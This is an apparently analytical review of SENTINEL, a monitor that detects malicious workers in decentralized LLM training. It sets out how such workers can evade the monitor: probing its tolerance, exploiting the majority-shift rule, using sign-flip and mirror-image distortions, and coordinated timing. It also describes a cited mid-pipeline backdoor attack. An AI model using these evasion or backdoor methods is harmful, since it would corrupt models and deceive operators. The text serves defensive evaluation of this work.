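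Forgiveness lets a malicious worker send one false signal, behave for 100 steps, and repeat this for the rest of the run without ever reaching five flags. The verifier flags each false signal and protects the model from the worst damage, but a batch is discarded each time. If all 26 malicious workers in the standard grid did this, they would waste about 3% of the network's work.

### What happens to a tainted batch

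Suppose again that the worker at stage 8 of the third pipeline sends a false activation. The verifier behind stage 8 flags it and notifies the verifiers after later stages, which treat the batch as tainted. They don't count unusual outputs from stages 9 to 16 against the workers there, and they keep those outputs out of their references. The verifiers still pass the false activation on, so that the workers notice nothing and the pipeline keeps moving.

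In the backward pass, the verifiers replace the tainted batch's activation gradients with the EMA of past activation gradients. If the attacker falsified an activation gradient instead, only the stages before the attacker's receive the substitute. Each worker then computes a parameter gradient as usual and joins the all-reduce.

The substitute contains almost no information about the batch. It is also likely to be small, because if activation gradients from different texts had nothing in common, averaging over replicas and steps would shrink the EMA to about 12% of the usual length. The workers at stages 9 to 15 also combine the substitute with the false activation they received, which corrupts their parameter gradients. Stage 16 gets no substitute, because it computes its gradient directly from the loss. Its worker is honest, so the coordinator could tell it to discard the batch, but the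 pseudocode contains no such step.

Dolatabadi and colleagues considered sending zeros instead but worried that this would stall training in the affected pipeline. They still chose zeros for their SWARM version because they observed that training was more stable. One possible reason is that a zero activation gradient produces a zero parameter gradient whatever false input the worker received, while an EMA does not.

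However, a worker that receives a block of zeros can infer that a verifier flagged the batch. A malicious worker could start with a large distortion and reduce it until the zeros stop, thereby learning how much distortion the verifiers let through. The counter limits the worker to four failed attempts before the worker must wait for forgiveness.

The tainting rule doesn't help when a distortion stays just inside the limit at stage 8 and first crosses it at stage 11. The verifier at stage 11 counts a violation against an honest worker, because the procedure doesn't check earlier stages for the cause. In a fixed grid, the same worker is downstream of the attacker at every step, so five such batches are enough to get the honest worker banned.

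### When more than half of a stage looks wrong

Honest activations can also change all at once, for example when the data changes or the model enters a new phase of learning. All eight replicas of a stage then move away from the reference together. Without an exception for this case, the verifiers would mark every batch as tainted and training would stop. Under SENTINEL's rule for natural shifts, the verifier therefore clears a stage's tainted batches and lets the new signals into the reference once more than half of the stage's remaining workers are out of range.

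This lets attackers defeat the check if they make up more than half of a stage's workers. If five of eight workers send the same kind of false activation, the verifier accepts them and soon uses their output as the reference for checking the three honest workers. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such an attack from a natural shift, and they exclude it by assuming an honest majority.

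But an honest majority at the stage is not always enough, because the rule counts workers that look abnormal, and honest workers can look abnormal too. For example, three of eight workers might be malicious. If mild distortions from earlier stages push two honest workers in other pipelines over the limit at the same step, five are out of range. The verifier then clears all five, including the three attackers, and adds their signals to the reference.

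If the coordinator keeps a trusted worker at every stage, it could use that worker to help tell an attack from a natural shift, but the rule does not do this. A natural shift would change the trusted worker's signals along with the others'. If five workers' signals changed and the trusted worker's did not, an attack would be the more likely explanation.

The pseudocode also protects honest workers less than the paper's description suggests. According to the description, training continues normally after a natural shift, and no measures are taken against the workers. In the pseudocode, the verifier raises the violation counts and bans workers before it checks whether more than half are out of range. Clearing the tainted batches does not reverse the counts or the bans. With β = 0.9, a gap between the old reference and the new signals shrinks by 10% per step, so 66% of it remains after four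 steps. A lasting shift of more than about one and a half times the allowed deviation would therefore produce roughly five violations in a row and remove every worker at the stage. The software used in the experiments may handle this differently, since honest workers were mostly not removed.

Short disturbances also distort the reference. Suppose that for a single step all activations at a stage are five times their normal size, and the verifier accepts them as a natural shift. They enter the EMA with a weight of 10%, which leaves it 40% too large, and it needs about 20 steps to come back within 5% of normal. Until then, normal activations look unusual. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that Pluralis had a similar problem with another EMA-based method, which limited the size of parameter gradients by comparing them with a running average. After a gradient blew up, the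 average took a long time to readjust and training suffered, so the team switched to fixed limits for each stage.

### Each SWARM trainer keeps its own reference

In a fixed grid, a verifier sees the signals of all eight replicas of a stage at every step. A SWARM trainer sees only the micro-batches that it carries itself. Trainers in Ryabinin and colleagues' design choose workers independently, and those in the SENTINEL version do not exchange activations with one another. Each trainer therefore keeps a reference for every stage and updates it with one signal at a time. For trainer i,

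$$m_{s,t}^{(i)}=\beta\,m_{s,t-1}^{(i)}+(1-\beta)\,h_{s,t}^{(i)}$$

Dolatabadi and colleagues ran 32 trainers and synchronized their references only once, at the end of the warm-up. The trainers' references and limits still stayed close to each other over a run of 2,500 steps. If they drifted apart, an honest worker could look normal to one trainer and abnormal to another, and so collect violations.

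The trainers share violation counts through a distributed hash table, a lookup table spread over many machines, which stores each count under the worker's identifier. When a trainer detects that a count has passed the limit, it bans the worker for all trainers. Sharing the counts catches an attacker faster, but it also adds up the false alarms of all 32 trainers. The run divided each training step into 128 micro-batches, so each of the eight workers at a stage processed about 16 of them, and an honest worker could in principle collect five violations in a single step. Dolatabadi and colleagues therefore stress that the limits need careful calibration in SWARM.

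One missed attacker can corrupt all the references because it processes micro-batches from many trainers. In ten steps, each trainer sends about 40 micro-batches through a given stage. If it picks among eight workers at random each time, the chance that it never picks a particular one is about 0.5%. So within ten steps, almost every trainer will have added some of the attacker's signals to its reference for that stage. Its references for later stages will also be affected, because the false activations are passed on to them.

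Once the references have moved far enough, honest signals start to fall outside the limits. The trainers then leave them out of their references, as they would any flagged signal, but still include the attacker's signals, so the error can sustain itself. In the fixed grid, the rule about more than half of the workers would eventually break this cycle by letting the honest signals back in. A SWARM trainer tests one worker at a time and can't detect that a majority of the stage is out of range, and the published pseudocode for trainers has no equivalent rule. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

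The SWARM experiments also compress activations by a factor of 25 for slow connections, and the trainers test the compressed arrays. They skip one column of each array because it corresponds to the tokens in the text and varies too much between batches to compare with an average. A worker could falsify that column without affecting any of the four distances, and the next stage would presumably reconstruct a wrong activation from it. The trainer knows the tokens, so it could check the column exactly, but the paper doesn't mention doing this.

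In real networks, the weights of a stage's replicas can differ, which adds variation that the simulated grid lacks. In Pluralis' public run, more than 1,700 consumer GPUs trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the internet. Snewin describes frequent failures in the all-reduce, with some workers able to average with only a tenth of their peers. New workers could also join with weights up to five rounds out of date. The replicas of a stage therefore drifted apart, and the software had to average their weights from time to time. A comparison of exact outputs would flag a worker with slightly old weights as dishonest. A statistical test can tolerate the difference if its limits are wide enough, but wider limits also give attackers more room. The public run did not test this approach, because its only verification was a weak check of the workers' code. Snewin lists stage-level verification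 among the things that should eventually follow.

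## How well does the monitor detect attacks in experiments?

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL mostly in simulation. The standard setup uses the 0.6-billion-parameter model on 8 pipelines of 16 stages. After the warm-up, the 26 malicious workers start attacking about six at a time, all with the same method.

The published percentages fit 24 attackers, or four groups of six, so two of the 26 probably never became active. With 24 attackers, a precision of 88.9% and a recall of 100%, for example, mean that the monitor banned all 24 and three honest workers.

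The table shows the results on C4. The number of steps is counted from a worker's first false signal to its ban, and averaged over the attackers that the monitor caught.

| What the malicious workers send | In place of activations: F1 / steps | In place of activation gradients: F1 / steps |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 100% / 6.5 | 100% / 6.4 |
| Ones | 100% / 6.3 | 94.1% / 1.0 |
| Random values | 100% / 6.5 | 100% / 1.0 |
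| All signs reversed | 100% / 6.4 | 0% / – |
| 1% of signs flipped | 100% / 6.3 | 0% / – |
| 10% of signs flipped | 100% / 6.5 | 0% / – |
| 30% of signs flipped | 94.1% / 70.9 | 0% / – |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | 94.1% / 13.2 | 100% / 7.3 |
| Correct values plus noise | 88.0% / 14.6 | 100% / 1.0 |
| Invisible noise (three settings) | 100% / 6.5 | 86–88% / 102–230 |

The monitor caught nearly every worker that sent false activations. Across twelve runs, it missed two attackers, both of which added noise to correct values, and it banned ten honest workers.

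Its results on activation gradients are much more uneven. In five of the twelve runs it caught every attacker, often at the first false signal. With invisible noise it caught about three quarters of the attackers, but only after 100 to 230 steps on average. It caught no attackers in the four runs where workers reversed or flipped signs. The average F1 is 98% for activations, 63% for activation gradients and 80.5% across all 24 runs.

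The paper reports no run in which a worker doubles or halves its signals, so the detection rate for ordinary rescaling is unknown.

### Why most bans take six steps

A worker is banned after five violations, but most bans took a little more than six steps. The rule for tainted batches probably explains the difference, because it also protects attackers further down the same pipeline. If two attackers are active in the same pipeline, the count for the second starts only after the first has left. With six attackers in random positions, each has on average 0.3 others ahead of it in its own pipeline. Waiting five steps for each of those adds 1.5 steps to the original five, for a total of 6.5. The same calculation for a grid of 256 workers gives about 7.8 steps, and the paper reports 7.96.

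These averages can also conceal a few very slow detections. Workers that flipped 30% of the signs took 71 steps to catch on average, while those that flipped 1% took six, although a larger distortion should be easier to detect. A single attacker that survived for about 1,550 steps would be enough to produce the 71-step average. In longer runs, for which the paper gives both medians and averages, the median is 5 steps and the averages range from 44 to 320.

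### Honest workers lose their places too

On FineWeb the monitor produced more false accusations. When attackers flipped 10% of the signs in their activations, precision fell to 51.1% and F1 to 67.6%. The monitor caught all 24 attackers but also banned 23 of the 78 honest workers at the open stages. The attackers lasted 3.6 steps on average, fewer than the five a ban normally requires, so some of them presumably had violations against them before they attacked.

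The monitor also banned far more honest workers than attackers on OpenWebText, another collection of web text, when attackers flipped signs in their activation gradients. With 1% of signs flipped, it banned four attackers and 29 honest workers. With 10% flipped, it banned one attacker and 18 honest workers.

The paper reports 100% precision for the runs without an attack, which presumably means that the monitor banned nobody. If so, attacks cause most false bans, not unusual text. An attacker could therefore do harm by getting honest workers banned, even if it is caught itself. F1 doesn't capture this risk because it ignores the total number of honest workers.

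Nearly all of these figures come from single runs, but the team repeated two of the activation attacks with five random seeds each. Invisible noise gave an F1 of 100% every time. Activations from 100 steps earlier gave an average of 99.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The main results give 94.1% for the same attack, which is too low for that run to have been one of the five. Either the settings changed between the experiments, or results vary more than they did across the five runs.

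### Mixed attacks and larger models

In the mixed tests, three of the eight workers at each open stage are malicious, and each uses a randomly assigned attack. Most of these runs include attacks on both activations and activation gradients. The tests of the 4-billion-parameter model and two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, used only attacks on activations. They therefore didn't include the sign attacks on activation gradients that the monitor had failed to detect in the smaller model.

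| Run with mixed attacks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, C4 | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% |
| 0.6 billion, FineWeb | 81.8% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| 0.6 billion, OpenWebText | 91.9% | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| 0.6 billion, compressed signals | 97.0% | 88.9% | 92.8% |
| Llama-4 design, 0.4 billion | 73.5% | 92.3% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 design, 1 billion | 94.6% | 97.2% | 95.9% |
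| Llama-3 design, 4 billion | 94.9% | 68.6% | 79.6% |
| 0.25 billion, 30,000 steps, three datasets | 73–91% | 86–92% | 82–89% |
| 0.6 billion, 30,000 steps, three datasets | 76–89% | 86–89% | 81–89% |
| SWARM, attacks on activation gradients | 100% | 75.0% | 85.7% |
| SWARM, attacks on both signals | 100% | 66.7% | 80.0% |

According to the paper's introduction, F1 scores are consistently above 90%, but the conclusion puts them above 85%. Of the 15 runs in the table, two exceed 90% and nine exceed 85%. The average for the separate attacks on C4 is 80.5%, which is below both thresholds. Neither summary matches the full set of results, though the monitor clearly works against most of the attacks in the paper.

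Recall also depends on the mix of attacks in the test. If each attacker were equally likely to target either signal and to use any of the paper's seven methods, one in seven would reverse or flip the signs of its activation gradients. The monitor would miss these attackers, so recall would be about 86% even if it caught all the others. A real attacker doesn't choose its method at random, so recall against one that has read the paper could be close to zero or close to 100%, depending on its goal.

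Detection was less consistent when the size of the grid or the model changed. In a test with 256 workers, six of the 16 at each open stage were malicious. The monitor caught every worker that sent random values or invisible noise instead of activations, but only 20 of the 78 that added noise to correct activations. Its F1 for that last attack was 40.8%, compared with 88% in the standard grid.

With the 1.2-billion-parameter model, on 8 pipelines of 8 stages, the monitor missed every added-noise attack in both directions, so F1 was 0%. When attackers sent old activations, recall was 100% but precision was 37.5%, exactly the share of malicious workers at the open stages. The monitor must therefore have banned everyone at those stages, 15 malicious workers and 25 honest ones. An open run would then have had no volunteers left. The simulated model still finished with a loss close to normal, so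 either the bans came very late or the simulation kept the banned workers' layers running.

Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor needs to raise fewer false alarms in the 1.2-billion-parameter setup, which they say they tuned little. But they could still adjust the monitor's limits in trial runs, whereas the coordinator of an open run would have to choose them before knowing which attacks to expect. The two mixture-of-experts models are a better test of limits chosen in advance, because the team reused the settings from the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The monitor achieved an F1 of 95.9% on one, but on the other it banned 13 honest workers along with 36 attackers.

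The monitor missed almost a third of the attackers in the 4-billion-parameter run, the largest in the paper. That run was also very short. At 96 passages of 1,024 tokens per step, the model trained on about 0.5 billion tokens in 5,000 steps, or one token for every eight parameters. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a public run from May 2026 in which an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 531.8 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as many.

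The 30,000-step runs are a somewhat better test of how the monitor performs over long training. Half of the workers at each open stage are malicious, a larger share than in the standard setup, but only one attacks at a time. The 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained on about 3 billion tokens, and by the end the monitor had permanently banned between 5 and 12 honest workers, depending on the dataset. A run of several months would give the monitor many more chances to ban honest workers, and none of the experiments shows how quickly these mistakes accumulate.

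### Removing parts of the detector

The team also removed parts of the monitor to find out which ones matter. The long memory of the reference was essential. With β set to 0, which leaves only the latest average over the replicas, precision fell to 23.1% and the final loss rose to 6.25. With full recall, a precision of 23.1% means that 24 of the 104 banned workers were attackers, so the monitor had again banned every worker at the open stages.

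One likely reason is that a single false activation accepted by the verifier makes up an eighth of the next reference when there is no memory, but only an eightieth when β is 0.9.

The exact value of β seems to matter less. F1 was 97.3% at 0.6 and 94.7% at 0.99, compared with a reported 100% for the normal settings. This comparison is loose because the paper says the attackers sent old activations, but the row for the normal settings repeats the main results for invisible noise, where the score was higher. The percentages for 0.6 and 0.99 also fit 36 attackers instead of 24.

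In another test, the monitor used only one of its four distances at a time against mixed attacks on C4.

| Distance | Precision | Recall | F1 | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-flip ratio | 42.9% | 83.3% | 56.6% | 8.88 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 40.0% | 94.4% | 56.2% | 6.33 |
| Normalised Euclidean | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 10.27 |
| Mean absolute difference | 71.1% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 3.88 |
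| All four | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% | 3.83 |

The full monitor banned 7 honest workers, while the sign-flip ratio alone banned 40 and the Wasserstein distance alone banned 51. This makes the precision column look contradictory at first, because the full monitor flags a worker if any of the four distances is out of range. On the same signals, it must therefore raise at least as many false alarms as each distance alone.

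The signals probably differed, because each distance used alone missed some attackers that the others would have caught. Those attackers kept damaging the model and distorting honest workers' signals, and the verifiers then flagged those workers. The high final losses fit this explanation. A missed attack can therefore lower precision as well as recall.

Of the four distances, only the mean absolute difference kept training close to normal by itself. The monitor still banned 13 honest workers in that run, so the other three distances seem useful, at least against this mix of attacks.

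A short warm-up leads to false bans, but even with one, the monitor caught most attackers in tests with invisible noise. When workers sent old activation gradients, their age made little difference to detection. Detection stayed high even when the gradients were only a few steps old and should have closely resembled the current ones.

### Attackers who strike together or know the method

In these experiments, "collusion" means that malicious workers attack at the same time. When three of the eight workers at each open stage were malicious and used the invisible noise attack, the monitor remained effective as long as no more than 60% of the malicious workers attacked at the same time. Above 60%, false bans rose considerably.

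If 60% of the 39 malicious workers (about 23) are active and their positions are random, about 4% of pipelines contain no active attacker, compared with 28% when a quarter are active. The verifiers therefore have hardly any untainted signals for updating their references. The attackers also shield one another for longer. If all 39 started together, the rule for tainted batches alone would raise the average time to a ban from about six steps to about 16.

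Someone who owns 30 of the malicious workers could exceed this limit by activating them all at once. The standard tests activate 25% of the malicious workers at once, the 4-billion-parameter run 20% and the mixed SWARM run 15%, all well inside the range where detection works. None of the tests covers malicious workers that divide up roles or agree on what to send.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested an attacker that knows how the monitor works, including its decay rate. The attacker keeps a running average of its own signals and uses it to build false ones that drift towards a fixed target. A quarter of the workers at each open stage were malicious. The monitor reached an F1 of 100% for both activations and activation gradients.

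The test covers one fixed attack, which the attackers didn't adapt to the verifier's limits or reactions. The attack was also crude, since without verification it raised the loss to 7.78, the same as sending an array of ones. A detector that catches such an attack may still miss one designed to stay within its limits, and finding out would take many attempts by people trying to evade it. The paper warns that the method may not generalize to every attack strategy.

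### The SWARM run on 128 cloud machines

The most realistic experiment used real machines and SWARM's random routing. Dolatabadi and colleagues rented 128 GPU instances from Amazon's cloud, one for each worker, and ran the 32 trainers on four CPU machines. They trained the 0.6-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb. Three of the eight workers at each open stage were malicious.

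In the first run, the attackers falsified only activation gradients, and the monitor caught 75% of them. In the second, they attacked both kinds of signal, and it caught two thirds. The monitor banned no honest workers in either run, so SWARM's worst case, in which trainers accuse an entire stage, did not occur. Training broke down under attack in the unverified run but continued in the protected ones. The paper attributes the low recall to attacks too weak to disrupt training.

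Conditions were still easier than in a network of volunteers, because all workers at the open stages had the same type of GPU and the team controlled every machine. The paper shows the loss only as a curve and gives no detection speeds, so it is unclear how long the attackers were active before they were banned. Compression may also have hidden some attackers. In a separate simulation with compressed signals, the monitor caught none of the workers that added random noise to their activations.

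No independent replication or critique of these results appears to have been published by October 2026, and Pluralis' own later runs don't confirm them either. It is unclear whether its 2026 runs monitored activations at all, and Pluralis doesn't list SENTINEL among the research behind Agora, its current training system. In the latest run, a 13-billion-parameter test in September, workers sent micro-batches directly to one another instead of through central trainers, so the SWARM version of the monitor would have to be placed elsewhere in the network to protect a run like this.

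## Is an attack that escapes the monitor harmless?

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attackers their monitor misses do little harm. They plotted detection scores against final losses for more than 75 attack set-ups, and the attacks that most raised the loss usually had high detection scores. They also give a theorem that undetected workers can shift the outcome of training only by an amount proportional to the monitor's alarm threshold. If they are right, it matters little that the monitor misses a quarter or a third of the attackers in some runs.

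### From the alarm threshold to the trained model

The proof begins by assuming that malicious workers make up a share γ of the stage, with γ below one half, and that each adds an error of size at most ε to its activation. These workers contribute a share γ of the running average, so the reference moves by at most γε.

The proof then asks how far such an error can move the measured distance between signal and reference. It assumes that the distance measure is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its value changes by at most L times the change in its inputs. The signal changes by at most ε and the reference by at most γε, so the distance changes by at most L(1 + γ)ε. The verifier raises an alarm when the distance deviates from its usual value by more than τ. An error therefore causes no alarm if

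$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\tau}{L(1+\gamma)}$$

A false activation also changes the parameter gradient of the stage, averaged over its replicas. The proof puts this change at no more than γG_sε, where the amplification factor G_s describes how strongly stage s and the stages after it react to a change in the activation. Inserting the largest ε from the previous step gives the largest gradient error that unnoticed workers can supposedly cause:

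$$\zeta=\gamma\,G_s\,\frac{\tau}{L(1+\gamma)}$$

The last step covers training with momentum SGD, an optimizer that moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients. After T steps,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t)\rVert^2\ \le\ \frac{\mathcal L_0-\mathcal L^*}{a\,T}+\frac{b\,\zeta^2+c\,\sigma^2}{a}$$

The left side is the average squared length of the true gradient. On the right, ℒ₀ is the initial loss, ℒ* is a lower bound on the loss, σ² measures the noise from random batches, and a, b and c depend on the learning rate, the momentum and the smoothness of the loss. The first term approaches zero as training gets longer, but the second remains, and the attackers' contribution to it grows with ζ and therefore with τ.

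In the main text, Dolatabadi and colleagues describe this as a bound on how far the solution can deviate from the optimum. The formula gives a weaker guarantee, because a small gradient means only that the loss is nearly flat around the current weights, which can also happen where the loss is high. The theorem also assumes a fixed threshold, but in the real monitor, accepted distances help set later limits, so false signals that pass can widen the limits for the next ones.

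### An unnoticed error can still be large

The proof has a gap where it derives a limit on the error from the alarm threshold. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that every error below τ/(L(1 + γ)) goes unnoticed, but the theorem depends on the converse, that every unnoticed error is below that size. They state the converse without proof in the discussion that follows, where they write that a worker can remain undetected "only if" its error is that small.

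Lipschitz continuity can't close this gap, because it limits how much the distance may change but doesn't require it to change at all. The normalised Euclidean distance, for example, stays the same if a worker multiplies its activation by 100. If unnoticed errors had to be smaller than τ/(L(1 + γ)), one could also choose ever larger values of L and reach the absurd conclusion that no error ever goes unnoticed. Larger values are equally valid in the proof, because a measure that satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 1 also satisfies it with L = 1,000.

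For the mean absolute difference D₁, a weaker limit does hold. Let h be the correct activation, δ the error, m the reference and U the verifier's upper limit on the distance. If the false activation h + δ passes, the triangle inequality gives

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\delta_i|\ \le\ D_1(h+\delta,\,m)+D_1(h,\,m)\ <\ U+D_1(h,\,m)$$

The average unnoticed error is therefore smaller than the alarm limit plus the honest signal's distance from the reference. In the earlier toy example of the four distances, the honest signal was 0.10 from the reference and the upper limit was 0.16, so an unnoticed error can average up to 0.26 per number. The theorem's formula gives 0.048 for the same case, with a quarter of the workers malicious. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the error could still be 0.20 even if the verifier accepted only signals exactly 0.10 from the reference.

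An error of that size is possible in the example. The reference was (0.6, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8) and the honest signal was (0.5, −0.3, 0.1, 0.9). The honest signal's mirror image on the other side of the reference is (0.7, −0.5, 0.3, 0.7), which differs from the honest signal by 0.20 in every position. The mirror image's mean absolute difference from the reference is still 0.10. Its normalised Euclidean distance is 0.04 instead of 0.05, and the other two measures don't change. The mirror image reverses the part of the activation that depends on the text, which later stages need to predict the next token.

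In the experiments, workers that reversed all the signs of their activation gradients introduced an error twice as large as the signal itself, yet the monitor caught none of them on C4. If the reference for activation gradients is close to zero, as the failure of all four measures suggests, reversing the signs leaves the gradients about as far from it as before. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a written proof only for activations and say that it extends easily to activation gradients, but these missed attacks show that an undetected error can be large there too.

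### Amplification and momentum

Even a small unnoticed error could grow on its way through the network. The amplification factor is a product over all later stages:

$$G_s=L_\theta^{(s)}\prod_{j>s}L_f^{(j)}$$

L_θ limits how much a change in the stage's weights can change its output, and each L_f is the largest factor by which a later stage can amplify a change in its input. A false activation from stage 3 of 16 passes through 13 later stages. If each can amplify the error by a factor of 1.1, the error can grow by a factor of at most about 3.5. With a factor of 1.5 per stage, the limit is about 195, and with a factor of 2 it is 8,192. Dolatabadi and colleagues don't estimate these factors for any of their models, so the theorem gives no numerical bound on the harm. They conclude that early stages are the most vulnerable and suggest stricter limits there as future work.

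The error may grow more than the formula indicates. The proof multiplies the error by the later stages' factors once, which gives the change in the final output. But a parameter gradient depends on the error signal propagated back from that output. If the later stages are linear, the chain rule applies their factors twice, once on the forward pass and once on the backward pass, so a factor of 195 becomes about 38,000. These are worst-case limits, and real networks usually amplify most errors far less.

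The formula for ζ also includes only the malicious workers at one stage. But a false activation contaminates its whole pipeline, so once all 26 attackers are active, the share of contaminated gradients at a stage can be close to 100%, even though γ is 25%.

The convergence step doesn't cover the usual optimizer settings either. It requires *a* to be positive and another constant in the proof to be negative, which is possible only if the momentum is below 1/√5, or about 0.45. A common choice is 0.9. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained their models with AdamW, which the theorem doesn't cover. Without momentum or attackers, their result matches a known rate for ordinary SGD. A better proof could probably extend it to higher momentum, since the restriction seems to come from loose inequalities. That proof would still need a valid limit on unnoticed errors.

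### How many malicious workers still leave an honest majority?

The theorem assumes that fewer than half of the workers at each stage are malicious. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a separate lemma about when random placement makes this likely. With p stages, d replicas per stage and an accepted failure probability ε, the total number of malicious workers may be at most

$$b\le\frac{dp}{2}-p\sqrt{\frac d2\,\ln\frac p\varepsilon}$$

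The first term is half of all workers. The second is a safety margin, needed because random placement puts more malicious workers at some stages than at others. For the standard grid of 16 stages with eight replicas each, and a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives 64 − 87 = −23. The limit is negative, so the lemma guarantees nothing for this grid, however few workers are malicious. The limit would reach one malicious worker only if the coordinator accepted a failure probability of around 30%.

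The lemma's limit on malicious workers is stricter than necessary because it relies on general-purpose inequalities. Calculating directly from the binomial distribution gives a higher limit. The table compares the two limits for 16 stages and a failure probability of 1%.

| Replicas per stage | Total workers | Malicious workers allowed by the lemma | Allowed by direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
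| 8 | 128 | none | 7 (5%) |
| 16 | 256 | 5 (2%) | 35 (14%) |
| 64 | 1,024 | 266 (26%) | 307 (30%) |

In a large network, it is reasonable to assume that every stage has an honest majority. With 64 replicas per stage, more than a quarter of all workers can be malicious and the assumption will very probably still hold. With eight replicas per stage, the size in most of the experiments, even the exact figure for how many malicious workers can be tolerated is only 7 of 128, and the standard runs had 26. Those runs kept an honest majority by placing exactly two malicious workers at every open stage.

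Both calculations describe a single random placement. Volunteers join and leave during a real run, the monitor bans some of them, and every change is another chance for a stage to lose its honest majority. If workers can choose their stage, neither calculation applies, because an attacker can concentrate its machines at one stage.

### What the missed attacks cost

The experiments measure the harm of missed attacks directly. The table shows the C4 runs in which the monitor missed some or all of the workers attacking activation gradients. The clean run without a monitor ended at a loss of 3.821.

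| False activation gradients | Loss without monitor | Loss with monitor | Perplexity with monitor, compared with clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signs reversed | 3.893 | 3.893 | +7% |
| 1% of signs flipped | 3.982 | 3.990 | +18% |
| 10% of signs flipped | 3.994 | 3.982 | +17% |
| 30% of signs flipped | 3.933 | 3.944 | +13% |
| Invisible noise (90% setting) | 4.218 | 3.968 | +16% |
| Invisible noise (95% setting) | 4.174 | 3.954 | +14% |
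| Invisible noise (99% setting) | 4.176 | 3.943 | +13% |

Undetected attacks have a small effect compared with the attacks that the monitor stops, some of which raise the loss above 10. The model still trains and its predictions remain useful. Dolatabadi and colleagues call the effect negligible, but the largest gap, 0.17, is about 20 times the standard deviation of 0.008 that they measured across random seeds for another attack, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

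In the team's own clean runs on FineWeb, the 0.6-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 3.840 after 5,000 steps, and the 4-billion-parameter model reached 3.668. In runs this short, the 0.17 increase in loss from the missed attack is therefore about as large as the reduction from using a model almost seven times the size.

The damage is similarly large when measured in training time. The clean 0.6-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 3.821 on C4 after 5,000 steps and 3.347 after 30,000. If loss falls steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps, a clean run would need only about 2,600 steps to reach 3.99. Loss usually falls faster early in training, so the real figure is probably somewhat higher. Even so, the attackers cancelled out a large part of the work that everyone else did after the warm-up, which would matter to volunteers who donate or rent out their GPUs.

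On OpenWebText, one of these attacks did slightly more damage with the monitor than without it. When workers flipped 1% of the signs in their activation gradients, the loss was 3.957 without the monitor and 3.990 with it, compared with 3.778 in the clean run. The monitor had banned many honest workers and few attackers. The 0.03 difference comes from single runs and may be noise, but the loss with the monitor was still 0.21 higher than in the clean run, which means 24% higher perplexity.

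Some missed attacks were almost harmless. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the monitor caught none of the workers that added noise to their activations, and the loss rose only from 3.723 to 3.738. When the workers added noise to activation gradients instead, the monitor again caught none of them, but the loss rose to 3.805. A low detection rate therefore doesn't reliably indicate low harm, even within the same model and the same type of attack.

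A small rise in loss can also hide a serious problem inside the network. Suppose two of the eight workers at an open stage reverse the signs of their activation gradients. The average signal reaching the stage before them is then (6 − 2)/8, or half its normal strength. If the attackers are in random pipelines, the signal halves again at each earlier open stage, and after five open stages only about 3% is left. Once nearly all the attackers were active, the first nine of the 16 layers would have received almost no usable signal, while the last layers continued to learn normally. Yet the final loss rose by only 0.07. The attackers joined in groups during the run, so this state didn't last long. None of the experiments shows how it would affect a model over months of training.

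### A backdoor that leaves the loss unchanged

Dolatabadi and colleagues designed their monitor mainly to stop attackers from disrupting training. In an appendix, they list other threats to decentralized training, including backdoors, privacy violations, and workers that contribute little or exaggerate their contribution. The final loss is a poor measure of these harms, because an attacker may have no reason to raise it or may have good reason to keep it low.

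Lu and colleagues tested only untargeted pipeline attacks, which make the model worse in general. Anyone who watched the loss would eventually notice them. A backdoor is a targeted attack that makes the model do what the attacker wants when its input contains a particular trigger, and behave normally otherwise.

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, showed that a worker at a single middle stage can implant a backdoor. They split a one-billion-parameter Llama model into four stages and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled the second stage and saw neither the text nor the model's answers. Ersoy and Blagoev work at Gensyn, the company behind Verde.

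After training, Ersoy and colleagues gave the model harmful requests and had a separate safety model judge the answers. About 80% of the answers were safe without an attack, compared with only 6% with the attack and the trigger. The attack barely changed the validation loss, and without the trigger the attacked model behaved much like the clean one. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of harmful requests.

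This result weakens one reason for trusting only the ends of the pipeline, because it shows that a backdoor can also come from the middle. Dolatabadi and colleagues have honest participants run the first layer and the last two, partly because they regard these as the key places for poisoned data, backdoors and manipulated labels.

The experiment by Ersoy and colleagues doesn't show that the attack would succeed in a network with several replicas of each stage. They had only one worker per stage, so no replica held a second copy of the attacker's layers. They also studied only the fine-tuning of a small existing model and did not test the attack against an activation monitor. In a grid with eight replicas, the coordinator could compare a worker's weights with those of a trusted replica, or recompute some of the worker's outputs. The coordinator would also have to protect the all-reduce, through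 which a false contribution can reach every replica.

Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary of the work for a general audience, warns that learning-based verification may provide no security against such attacks, because performance on the training task stays normal. For a check that relies on the loss, this follows from the results. For an activation monitor, it is plausible but unproven, since some of a model's internal signals can change while its loss stays the same. The monitor also receives only the signals from training text, so if the trigger never occurs there, it has no signals from the behaviour it needs to detect.

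Privacy attacks are even harder to detect this way, because a worker can send correct results while trying to infer something about the training text from the activations it receives.

### Workers that do less than their share

A free-rider wants the reward or the finished model without doing all the work. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe this problem but don't test it separately, although some of their attacks would also save work. The monitor catches the crudest of these, sending zeros, within a few steps, but a careful free-rider would choose something less conspicuous.

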